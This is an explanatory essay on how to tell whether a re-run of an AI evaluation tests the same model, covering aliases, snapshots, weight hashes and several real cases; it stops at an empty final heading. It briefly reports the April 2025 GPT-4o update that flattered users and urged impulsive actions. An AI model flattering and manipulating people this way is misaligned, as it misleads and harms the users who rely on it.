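# Identity and reproducibility of evaluated AI models: when a re-run tests the same model

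## What a second party needs in order to repeat an evaluation

To evaluate an AI model, someone gives it a set of tasks, scores the answers and publishes the result, usually as a percentage. Companies quote this score when they sell the model, regulators when they decide what to allow, and researchers when they compare it with other models. They all treat the score as a fact about one particular model, so they need to know which model was tested. Anyone who wants to check the score also needs access to that same model.

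In an invented example, a publisher reports that a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, answered 72% of a 198-question multiple-choice science test correctly. Four other parties set out to repeat the test. B downloads the same weights and runs them on its own machines. C follows the published training recipe and trains a model from scratch. D waits six months, then sends the questions to an online service, requesting the model by the name the publisher used. E has only the model card. Which of them tested the same model?

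Most people would pick B, which is a decent answer, but B's machines and software differ from the publisher's. C did everything the developer did and will still end up with different numbers inside the network. D typed the exact name given in the publication. Going further requires knowing what the parts are.

### From weights to a score

A language model is a neural network, a long calculation containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which together with the network's architecture (the layout of the calculation) determine its output probabilities. The weights change at every step of training, so developers save copies, called checkpoints, as they go. They also save checkpoints during fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished network to a particular purpose. One training run can leave hundreds of checkpoints, so if a publication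 names only the run, a second party can't tell which file to download.

The network takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. For a test question, it might assign 0.6 to "A", 0.3 to "B", 0.1 to "C" and almost nothing to "D". The weights supply only these probabilities. A program then produces the answer by sampling, which means it draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again. When the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, one different word near the start can change the rest of the argument, because each draw depends on the earlier ones.

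Temperature controls how often the program draws less likely tokens. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. T = 1 leaves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 unchanged, while T = 0.5 turns them into 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At T = 0, by convention, the program always takes the most likely token. A second party who sets the temperature to zero to reduce noise can also change the expected score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a true/false test on which the model's probability of answering correctly varies evenly across questions, from one third to one. At T = 1, the expected score is two thirds. At T = 0, the same model answers correctly every question where that probability exceeds one half, so its expected score on the same test is three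 quarters, about eight percentage points higher.

Besides the weights, a second party needs up to three other components to reproduce a published score. The inference engine is the software that loads the weights and generates text from them. The harness is the software that gives the model the test's tasks and scores its answers; a harness that accepts only a bare letter will mark "The answer is C" as wrong even when C is correct. The scaffold is the set of prompts, tools and control loop that lets the model act as an agent during a test, for example by searching the web or running code over many steps. A plain multiple-choice test needs a harness but no scaffold.

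The only part of this that D handles is a harness. D sends questions to a served configuration, which is everything that produces the answer: weights, system prompt (the provider's standing instructions to the model), filters, sampling settings, inference engine, hardware and routing. The provider can change any of these, and may even point the old name at new weights. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee D the same answer twice either. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government bodies that test AI, warns that outputs still vary, for instance because of how a provider batches requests.

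E has the model card, which is the developer's description of the model, its intended use and its test results. E can learn from it what the developer measured, but needs access to the model itself to get answers to the 198 questions.

### What "repeating" can mean

The publisher can check whether the measurement is steady by running the test again the next morning without changing anything. If B runs it with the publisher's weights, questions and harness, B may find a mistake in the publisher's set-up. Somebody else might write 198 new questions of the same sort and see whether the model again gets about 72% of them right. This tests the same claim with new materials, and success is evidence that the score did not depend on the original questions.

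Researchers use the same terms for different ways of repeating an evaluation, so it is safer to ask what each party held fixed. Angermeir, Amougou, Kreitz and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, adopt the Association for Computing Machinery's definitions, in which reproducibility means that a different team gets the same result with the original team's materials, and replicability means that it does so with its own. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, use replicability for the same data, code and model, reproducibility for the same model on new data, and robustness for the same data with different models. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026), which concerns questions about H5N1 bird flu, defines repeatability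 as agreement among answers to one identical prompt and reproducibility as agreement across rewordings of a question. By those definitions, GPT-5 was more reproducible than repeatable on 13 of 15 questions, which makes no sense to a reader who has the computing definitions in mind.

For D, nobody knows what was held fixed. Angermeir and colleagues had this problem when they tried to repeat published studies of commercial language models. The models had changed and the published materials had gaps, so the attempts fit neither of the computing definitions.

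Exact sameness matters less when a claim is about language models in general. If a dozen models can label party manifestos, for example, losing one does little harm to the claim that language models can do so. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera point to crowdsourced labelling of political texts, which social scientists accept because the pooled labels of different crowds come close to expert judgement, even though no one can hire the identical workers again. They add that critics often hold language models to a standard that older methods rarely meet. This is fair for general claims, but the publisher claims that *this* model scores 72%, and results from other models cannot confirm that score.

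### One and the same, or exactly alike

The word "same" can mean numerical identity, which is being one and the same thing, or qualitative identity, which is being exactly alike. The question about B, C, D and E does not distinguish between these meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* gives the example of a pan that is cold at one time and hot at another. It is numerically the same pan throughout, although its qualities have changed. Two new pans from one mould are qualitatively identical, but they are still two pans.

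Like the two new pans, B's file and the publisher's file are separate objects that match exactly, down to the last digit. Nobody would say that B tested a different model just because B's copy was on a different disk. People evidently talk about a model as they talk about a word or a symphony, as a repeatable type, and each running copy is an instance of that type. The useful question is then whether B and the publisher ran instances of the same type. Answering it requires an identity criterion, which is a rule for deciding when x and y are the same thing of a given kind.

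A rule for sameness must define an equivalence relation, which is a relation that is reflexive (everything is the same as itself), symmetric (if x is the same as y, then y is the same as x) and transitive (if x is the same as y and y is the same as z, then x is the same as z). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relative Identity* defines identity as an equivalence relation that also satisfies Leibniz's Law (if x and y are identical, whatever is true of one is true of the other).

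The rule that two models are the same if "they score within three points of each other" is reflexive and symmetric, but not transitive. If three models score 72, 74.5 and 77, the first is the same as the second and the second is the same as the third, but the first and third are different. This is a contradiction rather than just a hard borderline case, and it can arise under any rule of the form "close enough". The rule "one is a fine-tuned version of the other" is not symmetric if the direction of descent counts. The rule "they have equal weights, digit for digit" is reflexive, symmetric and transitive.

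A rule for deciding whether two models are the same must be an equivalence relation, but that is far from sufficient. "They have the same number of weights" meets this requirement, yet it is useless as a rule because it would count any two unrelated networks of equal size as the same model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives having the same shape as an example of an equivalence relation that is not identity.

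By Leibniz's Law, if a rule counts C's retrained network as the publisher's model, whatever the evaluation established about one must hold of the other under the same harness and settings. A rule that treats networks with different rates of right answers as the same model is therefore unsuitable for this evaluation, even if it is logically consistent. The networks must be compared by their underlying rates because the score from any single run is partly luck.

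### How far apart luck can put two runs

If we treat the 198 questions as a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, the standard error is the typical distance between the model's score on such a sample and the score it would get on the whole pool. For answers marked only right or wrong, Miller gives it as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of right answers and n is the number of questions. Here that is √(0.72 × 0.28 / 198), or about 3.2 percentage points, so the usual 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either way) around the publisher's 72% runs from about 66% to 78%. If the questions come in related groups, such as several about one passage of text, this formula understates the standard error. On one reading test, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated without accounting for the groups.

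The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, here √(3.2² + 3.2²), or about 4.5 points. If two parties each drew 198 fresh questions and tested the same model, their scores would differ by about nine points or more roughly one time in twenty.

But B and D reuse the publisher's 198 questions instead of drawing new ones, so chance in the choice of questions affects everyone equally. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), addresses this situation. NIST's summary, *New Report*, separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider stock of similar questions. The simple standard error is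 too large for benchmark accuracy, as NIST shows on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, also 198 in number.

How much too wide the margin is depends on how the model's chance of answering correctly varies from question to question, which the percentage doesn't show. A model that always gets 60% of the questions right, always gets 16% wrong, and has an even chance on each of the remaining 24% has an expected score of 72%. Only the last group varies between runs, so the standard error of the difference between two runs is 2.5 points. It would be zero if the model answered every question the same way each time, and the full 4.5 points if it had a 72% chance on every question. All three models have the same expected score, so if a publisher reports only the overall percentage, B can't tell whether a five-point gap is surprising.

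If the publisher and B each average ten answers to every question, the 2.5 points shrink to 0.8. Where the model answers in a single token, reading the probability of the right answer directly removes sampling randomness altogether. B can do this because it holds the weights, but D can do it only if the provider returns the probabilities. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera base their standard on repetition. They count a replication as successful when it recovers the same *distribution* of results, even if the answers don't match word for word. That seems right as a standard for scores, but it cannot show that the model was the same, since two different models may well have the same distribution of scores on 198 questions.

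### Reading a failed re-run

Suppose D gets 61%. Chance doesn't readily explain an 11-point gap, even under the widest of the assumptions above. The publisher's claim may have been wrong, either because of a scoring bug or because the publisher presented the best of several runs as typical. D's method may have differed in the temperature or the wording of the prompt. Or D may have tested a different model under the same name.

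Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, trace the difficulty to the fact that a published result contains two claims. The first is that some configuration had a certain property, and the second is that people who use the stated name will reach that configuration. If the second claim is true, a failed re-run suggests that the first is wrong or that the method differed. If the second may be false, the model may also have changed, and D cannot tell which explanation is right. The first claim may still be true of a system that nobody can find. Even if D had scored 72%, the model and the method could both have changed, with effects that cancelled out. B, by contrast, can compare the weights with the publisher's digit for digit and, if they match, rule out a difference in weights.

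*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) shows how quickly it can become impossible to determine what caused a result. Sarkar used one commercial service to test eight openly released models on extracting the structure of written prompts, and ranked them by consistency. An earlier version of the study also reported that models from two developers, DeepSeek and Zhipu, were inaccessible. Sarkar later noticed that the study's software stopped waiting after 60 seconds and logged any slower reply as a connection failure. Models that reason at length before answering can take longer than that, and one that Sarkar timed afterwards needed 77.7 seconds. The time limit therefore probably caused the reported failures. Sarkar withdrew the finding but could not confirm this explanation, because the service had since retired those models. Within ten weeks of the measurements, it had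 also retired four of the eight ranked models.

Better records would have narrowed the possibilities. NAAIMES advises evaluators to keep the full inputs and outputs, the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code, the prompt templates, and the sampling and scoring settings. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidance that closed in March 2026, describes consistent practices for reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". Sarkar kept 293 raw outputs, from which anyone can recompute most of the analysis, but no one can query the retired models through that service again. A reader could download the published weights of one of them and take up B's position, but Sarkar had requested the models by name and could not verify which weights produced the outputs.

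## What a model name refers to

D copied the model's name from the publication and sent it with every question. Whether this reached the same model depends on whether the name was an alias or a snapshot identifier. An alias is a name that the provider may redirect to a newer version. A snapshot is a checkpoint that the provider offers under a fixed identifier and promises not to replace. If the publisher reported an alias, D may have reached a model that did not exist when the publisher ran the test.

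It can be hard to tell from a model name whether it is an alias or a snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that version, such as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. The name claude-sonnet-4-6 has the same form but is a snapshot, because Anthropic stopped putting dates in its identifiers with the 4.6 generation. Anthropic says many people mistake the newer undated names for pointers to the latest version.

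One snapshot can also have several names. Customers who reach the dated Sonnet snapshot through Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service, have to request it as anthropic.claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929-v1:0. So comparing the names two parties report doesn't establish whether they used the same weights.

### Resolution, stability and bound claims

Ristea and Mavroudis define terms for describing what went wrong for D. A *resolution* is a mapping r from identifiers to system configurations, where r(i) is the configuration that identifier i leads to, or ⊥ if it leads nowhere. For D, i is the name in the publication, r is whatever routing the provider applies to that name, and r(i) is the served configuration that responds.

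The provider may route the same name to different configurations on different occasions, so the definition r(i; c) includes the occasion c. The context C is the set of occasions on which people want to rely on the name. It can cover a period, a group of users, a country or some combination. The name has *referential stability* over C if r(i; c) is the same configuration for every c in C. If the publisher tested in January and D in July, the name may have been stable throughout the publisher's test and still have referred to a different configuration by July. A claim that a name is stable is therefore of little use unless it specifies the users and period it covers.

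A claim is *bound* if the model name refers to some configuration and keeps referring to the same one throughout the context in which people will use the claim. Otherwise the claim is *unbound*. The publisher's 72% was bound for anyone who sent the same name on the same afternoon. If the provider redirected the name in March, the claim is unbound for D, even though the model the publisher tested did score 72%.

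Programmers have long dealt with the same problem. In Git, a widely used program for tracking versions of code, a branch name moves with each new change, much like an alias. A tag marks one release and by convention stays there, although people can move it. A commit hash is a string computed from the content, so any change to the content produces a different hash. If the publisher prints the hash of the weights file, B can compute the hash of the downloaded file and check that they match. D can't do this because it has no file. A hosted snapshot is more like a tag, since its stability depends on the provider keeping its promise not to change it.

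Ristea and Mavroudis's definition of stability has a gap. They call a name stable if it always leads to the same configuration, but unstable only if it leads to *materially* different ones. They count hardware as part of the configuration, so if a provider replaces a broken processor, the configuration changes, though probably not materially, and the name is neither stable nor unstable. What counts as material must depend on the claim being made. A new safety filter matters a great deal to a test of dangerous requests and probably very little to a science quiz.

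Small changes can also add up. If the provider makes one immaterial change a week, July's configuration may be far from January's even though each week's is close to the previous week's. D therefore has to compare July's configuration directly with January's.

### The system_fingerprint measurements

One of OpenAI's interfaces returns a string called system_fingerprint with each answer, which is a more detailed identifier than the model name. OpenAI says the string identifies the backend configuration that served the request, and has advised developers to treat a change in it as a sign that the system has changed.

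Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these strings, 11,600 for each of six model names. They sent the same prompt every time, in batches of 100 requests, from a single account at a stable internet address. They set the temperature to zero and fixed the seed (the number from which a program starts its random draws). Because only the time varied on their side, they attribute any variation in the strings to OpenAI's side.

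| Name requested | Kind of name | Distinct strings | Share of the commonest string |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | alias | 223 | 7.2% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | snapshot | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4o | alias | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | snapshot | 37 | 18.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | snapshot | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | snapshot | 77 | 14.8% |

The chance that two randomly chosen requests return the same string is at most the share of requests that return the most common string. For the steadiest of the six names, that share is below 19%. If the publisher and D had each recorded one string during those two months, they should have expected a mismatch at least four times in five, so they would have learned almost nothing from one.

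Ristea and Mavroudis's measurements do not fully support their conclusion that none of the six names, dated snapshots included, resolves stably enough for evaluation claims. Because they kept their own setup fixed, the changing strings are good evidence that something varied at OpenAI. That could have been the weights, the software version, the hardware or which group of machines handled the request. OpenAI does not publish exactly what the string encodes. For an evaluation, the variation matters only if it affects the answers, and the study did not compare answers across strings. Later in the paper, they treat the variation as noise that any method of recognising a model by its behaviour must tolerate, not as evidence that the model has changed.

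Their narrower conclusion, that system_fingerprint cannot serve as a stable reference, does follow. It is still unknown whether the snapshots' behaviour stayed the same. One could test this by recording answers to real test questions, along with the fingerprint returned with each one, and checking whether accuracy differs between fingerprints.

The strings contain some information about routing. The alias gpt-4o and the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 shared 121 strings, 94% of the snapshot's total. This fits OpenAI's documentation, according to which the alias pointed to that snapshot at the time. The other two gpt-4o snapshots shared no strings with any other name. The gpt-4.1 alias and its snapshot shared 156 strings, but the alias also returned 67 that the snapshot did not, compared with 7 the other way round. The two sets of requests may have happened to catch different rare strings, or the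 alias may sometimes have pointed elsewhere.

D may soon lose this evidence, because OpenAI has marked the field as deprecated and left it out of its newer interface.

### What Anthropic promises for a model ID

Anthropic says that it does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID, and that any updated version gets a new ID. The serving infrastructure can still change, including the router that directs requests, the sampling logic and the safety classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous content). These changes occasionally cause "minor differences in observable behavior". Anthropic tells customers who notice a shift under an unchanged ID that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause.

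If the publisher and D both used such an ID, and Anthropic kept its promise, they reached the same weights. Such an ID is much better than an alias, but it still falls short of strict referential stability, because Ristea and Mavroudis count routing, classifiers and inference settings as part of the configuration.

How much this matters depends on the test. Sampling can affect even a simple quiz. In Miller's true/false example, changing only the temperature moved the expected score by eight points. Nothing suggests that Anthropic makes changes of that size under a fixed ID, but it doesn't quantify "minor". In a test of whether a system refuses dangerous requests, the classifier may do the refusing, and a promise that covers only the weights then doesn't cover the component being tested.

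The policy also includes no commitment to announce infrastructure changes or publish their dates, so D cannot look up what changed between January and July.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI changed the system behind the name GPT-4o in ChatGPT several times within a few days in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began rolling out an update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

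The weights changed twice, and in between OpenAI altered the model's behaviour without changing the weights. During the rollout and the rollback, two people using the same model name at the same moment could reach different models. This can also happen at other times, because OpenAI tests candidate updates on a small share of users before launching them.

OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. By then it had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. When it withdrew the update, it told users in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that they were back on "an earlier version", which is not an identifier a researcher could cite.

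OpenAI's own tests of the update had mostly looked good before the launch, so anyone who repeated them on the Saturday might well have got the expected scores and concluded that nothing had changed. Ristea and Mavroudis say that researchers who had evaluated GPT-4o a few days earlier could not know whether their findings still held. That is right for people who had tested it in ChatGPT, but OpenAI's account covers only ChatGPT and gives no reason to think that the dated snapshots it sells to developers also changed.

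### The two models called o3

In December 2024, the non-profit ARC Prize tested a new OpenAI model called o3 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported a score of 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI released o3 to the public the following April, and ARC Prize tested it again. The released model scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025).

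The set has 100 puzzles. If the two scores are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference between 75.7% and 53% is about 6.6 points, so chance does not readily explain a gap of nearly 23 points. At the medium setting, o3 returned nothing for seven puzzles, which ARC Prize marked as wrong. Counting all seven as correct would raise the score only from 53% to 60%. At the high setting, o3 answered 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize left that result off its leaderboard because too few answers came back. ARC Prize also said the 82% probably overstates the model's ability, since o3 was more often right on the puzzles it finished first.

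OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the preview. OpenAI had fine-tuned the released model for chat and products, and provided less computing than the preview had used. It had also trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, but had not trained the released model directly on it. Any of these differences could have lowered the released model's score. OpenAI did not offer the preview's computing budget for the released model, so ARC Prize could not run it with that budget to separate their effects.

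A second drop often cited for o3 is weaker evidence of a difference between the preview and the released model. In December, OpenAI claimed that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reports that Epoch's own test of the released o3 in April gave about 10%. Epoch never tested the preview. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* notes that the institute took no part in OpenAI's runs, and suggests that OpenAI may have used a stronger scaffold, more computing or a different selection of problems (180, against Epoch's 290). BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* adds that OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure, which matched Epoch's. The models did differ, but this gap could have arisen even if they had been identical.

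"FrontierMath" is also something of an alias, because the test it refers to changes. Epoch AI puts a date in the name of each problem set and a version number on the test. In November 2025 it raised the token limit for models tenfold. In January 2026 it found faults affecting two of the hardest problems and adjusted scores it had already published. Anyone else re-running the test needs to know its version as well as the model's.

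### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well models can carry out cyberattacks. One of its tests, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step takeover of a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's new model, Mythos Preview, had completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that Mythos Preview had completed it in 6 of 10. AISI explained that it had received a newer checkpoint in the meantime.

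These counts alone do not show that the newer checkpoint was better. If the two were equally good, nine successes in twenty attempts would split at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test). In AISI's second simulation, Cooling Tower, the earlier checkpoint never succeeded and the newer one succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. If the earlier one also had ten attempts, the same test gives about 21%.

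Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) provides better evidence. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, including AISI's, into one index, and found the early checkpoint very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in cyber ability and the later version much stronger. This finding cleared up a public disagreement over whether Mythos Preview was notably better than GPT-5.5. In Epoch AI's view, the commentators who denied it were not necessarily wrong, because they were talking about the earlier version.

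In this case, whether the model changed is a separate question from whether its ability changed. AISI knew it had received a different checkpoint, so it could answer the first question without statistics. Someone in D's position, with only the name and the two scores, could not have answered either question.

### Tests before release

ARC Prize, in December 2024, and AISI, in its first evaluation of Mythos Preview, each tested a model before its final version reached users. Auditors and government institutes do this to find dangers early, and everyone else then applies their findings to the released product. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that the auditor and the users both need a way to know that the released system is the one the auditor tested.

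According to Epoch AI, the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to selected partners on 7 April was stronger than the one AISI first tested, so AISI's first results apparently understated the capabilities of the system those partners were using. The public version of o3, by contrast, did worse on ARC Prize's puzzles than the published score suggested. Readers therefore cannot correct for such differences by assuming that released models are always stronger, or always weaker, than the tested versions.

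Separate names remove some of the confusion. ARC Prize now calls the December model o3-preview, and Epoch AI writes "Early" and "April" after Mythos Preview. The o3-preview label keeps people from crediting the released o3 with 76%, but nobody can use it to repeat the test, because a customer who requests o3 gets the released model. To tie a pre-release result to a model that customers can use, the provider would have to release, under a snapshot name, the exact checkpoint that the auditor tested, and state that the two are the same. Outsiders would then have to trust that statement or find a technical way to check it.

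Regulators can face a similar problem after a release. In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's model Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, and authorities in Europe and the United States took action. Ristea and Mavroudis write that it remains unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI later deployed to fix the problem.

### Retired models

Anthropic gives each model ID its own retirement schedule. Once a provider has retired a model and its name no longer resolves to any configuration, r(i) = ⊥. A name that fails for everyone on every occasion is stable by the formal definition, because the result is the same each time. A bound claim therefore needs the second condition, that the name resolves to some configuration. If the publisher tested before the retirement and D tries afterwards, the name also fails to be stable over that context.

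A redirected model name does more damage than one that no longer works, because it gives D a score that looks like a re-run but may come from a model the publisher never tested. When a name no longer works, D gets no answers and knows that no re-run has taken place.

A provider that keeps a retired model's weights can repeat the test itself or let an auditor do so. Everyone else has to work from whatever records the original testers kept. A publisher who relies on a hosted snapshot could at least print the snapshot's retirement date next to the score, so that readers know how long they have to check the result. When a service retires a model with published weights, as Sarkar's did, others can still run the model from another copy.

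## Whether the weights are the model

Since a name can lead to different models, and one model can have several names, it is natural to identify a model by its weights instead. The argument for doing so has two premises:

1. An evaluation measures how a model's outputs depend on its inputs.
2. The weights, together with the architecture, fix how the outputs depend on the inputs.

So two parties who run the same weights in the same architecture evaluate the same model.

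Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed regulations, standards and academic papers in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* and reached a matching definition. They define an AI model as trained parameters and an architecture. The other components that take in questions and deliver answers belong to the surrounding AI system, so a system prompt and a temperature setting are not part of the model.

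If the argument works, the same weights guarantee the same evaluated model, but it doesn't follow that different weights make a different one. The first premise even suggests that they may not, because if all that matters is how outputs depend on inputs, two sets of weights that produce the same dependence should count as one model.

### What a hash and a signature establish

B can check a weights file by its hash. SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function, turns a file of any size into a string of 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Some different files must share a hash, because there are more possible files than strings, but nobody knows a practical way to find such a pair. If B's hash matches the one the publisher printed, B can safely assume that the files are identical. If the hashes differ, the files differ too, but B can't tell by how much, because one altered digit produces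 a mismatch just as an entirely different network does.

A hash also doesn't show who made the file, so an attacker who replaces both the file and the hash printed beside it will pass B's check. To address this, the publisher can sign the model with a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard for signing a whole bundle of files. The signer lists the hash of every file, which can include the configuration and tokenizer as well as the weights, and signs the list, so verification fails if any of the files changes.

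B still has to know that the key belongs to the publisher. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a system in which the developer's training software proves its identity and receives a certificate valid just long enough to sign one model. The system records the signature and certificate in a log, so the developer can notice if a rogue insider signs a model in its name. B can verify the signature even after the certificate expires.

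B can use a valid signature to check who signed the files and that nobody has altered them since, but not whether the signer tested them. To connect the files to the 72% score, the publisher has to print their hashes next to it.

### Different files, same function

Consider a network with one input x, two hidden neurons and one output y. Each hidden neuron multiplies x by a weight, adds a constant called a bias, and replaces a negative result with zero. The output is a weighted sum of the two:

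h₁ = max(0, 2x − 1)

h₂ = max(0, −x + 3)

y = 5h₁ + 4h₂

For x = 2, the neurons give 3 and 1, so y = 5 × 3 + 4 × 1 = 19. We now swap the two neurons and move each one's output weight with it.

| | Input weights | Biases | Output weights | y at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, −1 | −1, 3 | 5, 4 | 19 |
| Swapped | −1, 2 | 3, −1 | 4, 5 | 19 |

The outputs agree for every x because adding two numbers in either order gives the same sum. The files list the numbers in a different order, so their bytes and hashes differ.

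The same holds for a hidden layer of any size. Write the network as W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where W₁ and W₂ hold the weights, b₁ and b₂ hold the biases, and σ is the rule each neuron applies to its sum. Reordering the neurons with a permutation matrix P replaces W₁ with PW₁, b₁ with Pb₁, and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ. Because σ acts on each neuron separately, σ(Pz) = Pσ(z). PᵀP is the identity matrix, so the two reorderings cancel, leaving the output unchanged. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) gives the number of orderings as d! for a layer of d neurons, which is 3,628,800 for ten neurons.

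Rescaling adds infinitely many more versions. In the example, doubling the first neuron to max(0, 4x − 2) and halving its output weight to 2.5 leaves y unchanged. This works for neurons that cut off negative values, but not for every kind. *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence* (2023) adds that some other kinds allow sign flips instead. On a computer, reordering a sum of more than two numbers can change its last digits through rounding.

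Someone passing off a copied model as new could reorder its neurons to defeat a hash check. A more common cause of mismatched hashes is a change of file format. CNCF (2025), a foundation for cloud software, is developing a common format called ModelPack to replace proprietary ones. A converted file can hold the same weights with a different header or in a different order, so B should load both files and compare the weights directly. Some conversions also round the weights. Converting from the 16-bit format bfloat16 to ordinary 32-bit numbers preserves every value, but converting from 32 bits to 16 usually changes some of them.

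Some hashes are designed to tolerate changes to the weights. *Lightweight CNN Model Hashing with Higher-Order Statistics and Chaotic Mapping* (2025) computes a hash from only the largest weights in a network, to recognise pirated copies even if someone has altered them. This hash is too lenient for B because it doesn't check the smaller weights.

For the evaluation, B only needs a network that computes the same function, which is a weaker condition than having identical weights or identical files. But B cannot confirm this by asking 198 questions, since two networks may give the same answers to all of them and differ on the next. If the weights match, the function is guaranteed to match too, and B doesn't need to ask any questions to establish it.

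### Same weights, different answers

The second premise is true of the network itself, which takes in tokens and outputs probabilities. Most evaluations, however, score text answers to text questions, and several components outside the weights affect those answers.

The tokenizer splits the question into tokens and replaces each with a number. The network receives only these numbers, so if B pairs the publisher's weights with another model's tokenizer, the network may receive nonsense. The chat template adds markers showing where the user's message starts and ends. Without them, a model trained on conversations may continue the question instead of answering it. A provider can also change the system prompt, the sampling defaults or any safety filters without changing the weights, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT's system prompt in April 2025.

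The argument therefore uses "inputs" and "outputs" to mean questions and answers in the first premise, but tokens and probabilities in the second.

A defender of the argument can restrict the first premise to evaluations that fix the exact tokens and read the probabilities directly. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) scored multiple-choice tests this way in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, always taking the option the model scored highest, and repeated runs gave identical results. The conclusion holds for such tests, apart from rounding differences between machines, but not for tests of agents or of chatbots as customers use them.

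### Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1

In September 2026, Anthropic released one set of weights under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Its *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations "sharing identical model weights". Fable 5.1 is open to general users and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic relaxes some of these safeguards in Mythos 5.1, which it offers only to vetted people and organisations.

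If the weights are the model, Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same model, yet they scored differently on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% over 660 trials and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% over 990. If all the trials are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points, and a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in 25. The true error is probably smaller because both configurations attempted the same tasks. Since the weights are identical, the safeguards are the most likely cause of the gap.

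Anthropic's safeguard classifiers can block an answer or hand the conversation to a less capable model. In an audit of Fable 5.1's behaviour with the classifiers switched on, Anthropic sent blocked cybersecurity requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and blocked requests about biology or AI research to Claude Opus 5. Some of the answers credited to Fable 5.1 therefore came from other models' weights. The fallback made several of the audit's scores slightly worse because the substitute models behaved less well.

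Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported a similar arrangement for the previous version, Fable 5. According to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, Fable 5 scored slightly below Mythos 5 on Terminal-Bench because 20.9% of its trials fell back to Opus 4.8 partway through. Anthropic also changed one of Fable 5's safeguards without renaming the product. According to the revised system card, requests about developing language models now go to an Opus model.

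The different scores seem to violate Leibniz's Law, but someone who holds that the weights are the model can reply that safeguards are settings, so Anthropic tested one model in two ways. This reply is consistent and fits Anthropic's practice of stating which configuration it used for each test. But it means that nobody else can check a score without knowing which configuration and weights produced it.

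Even the name Mythos 5.1 doesn't identify a single configuration. The system card at one point describes Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards, but in the audit Anthropic ran it with every classifier except those for cybersecurity.

### Rounded weights

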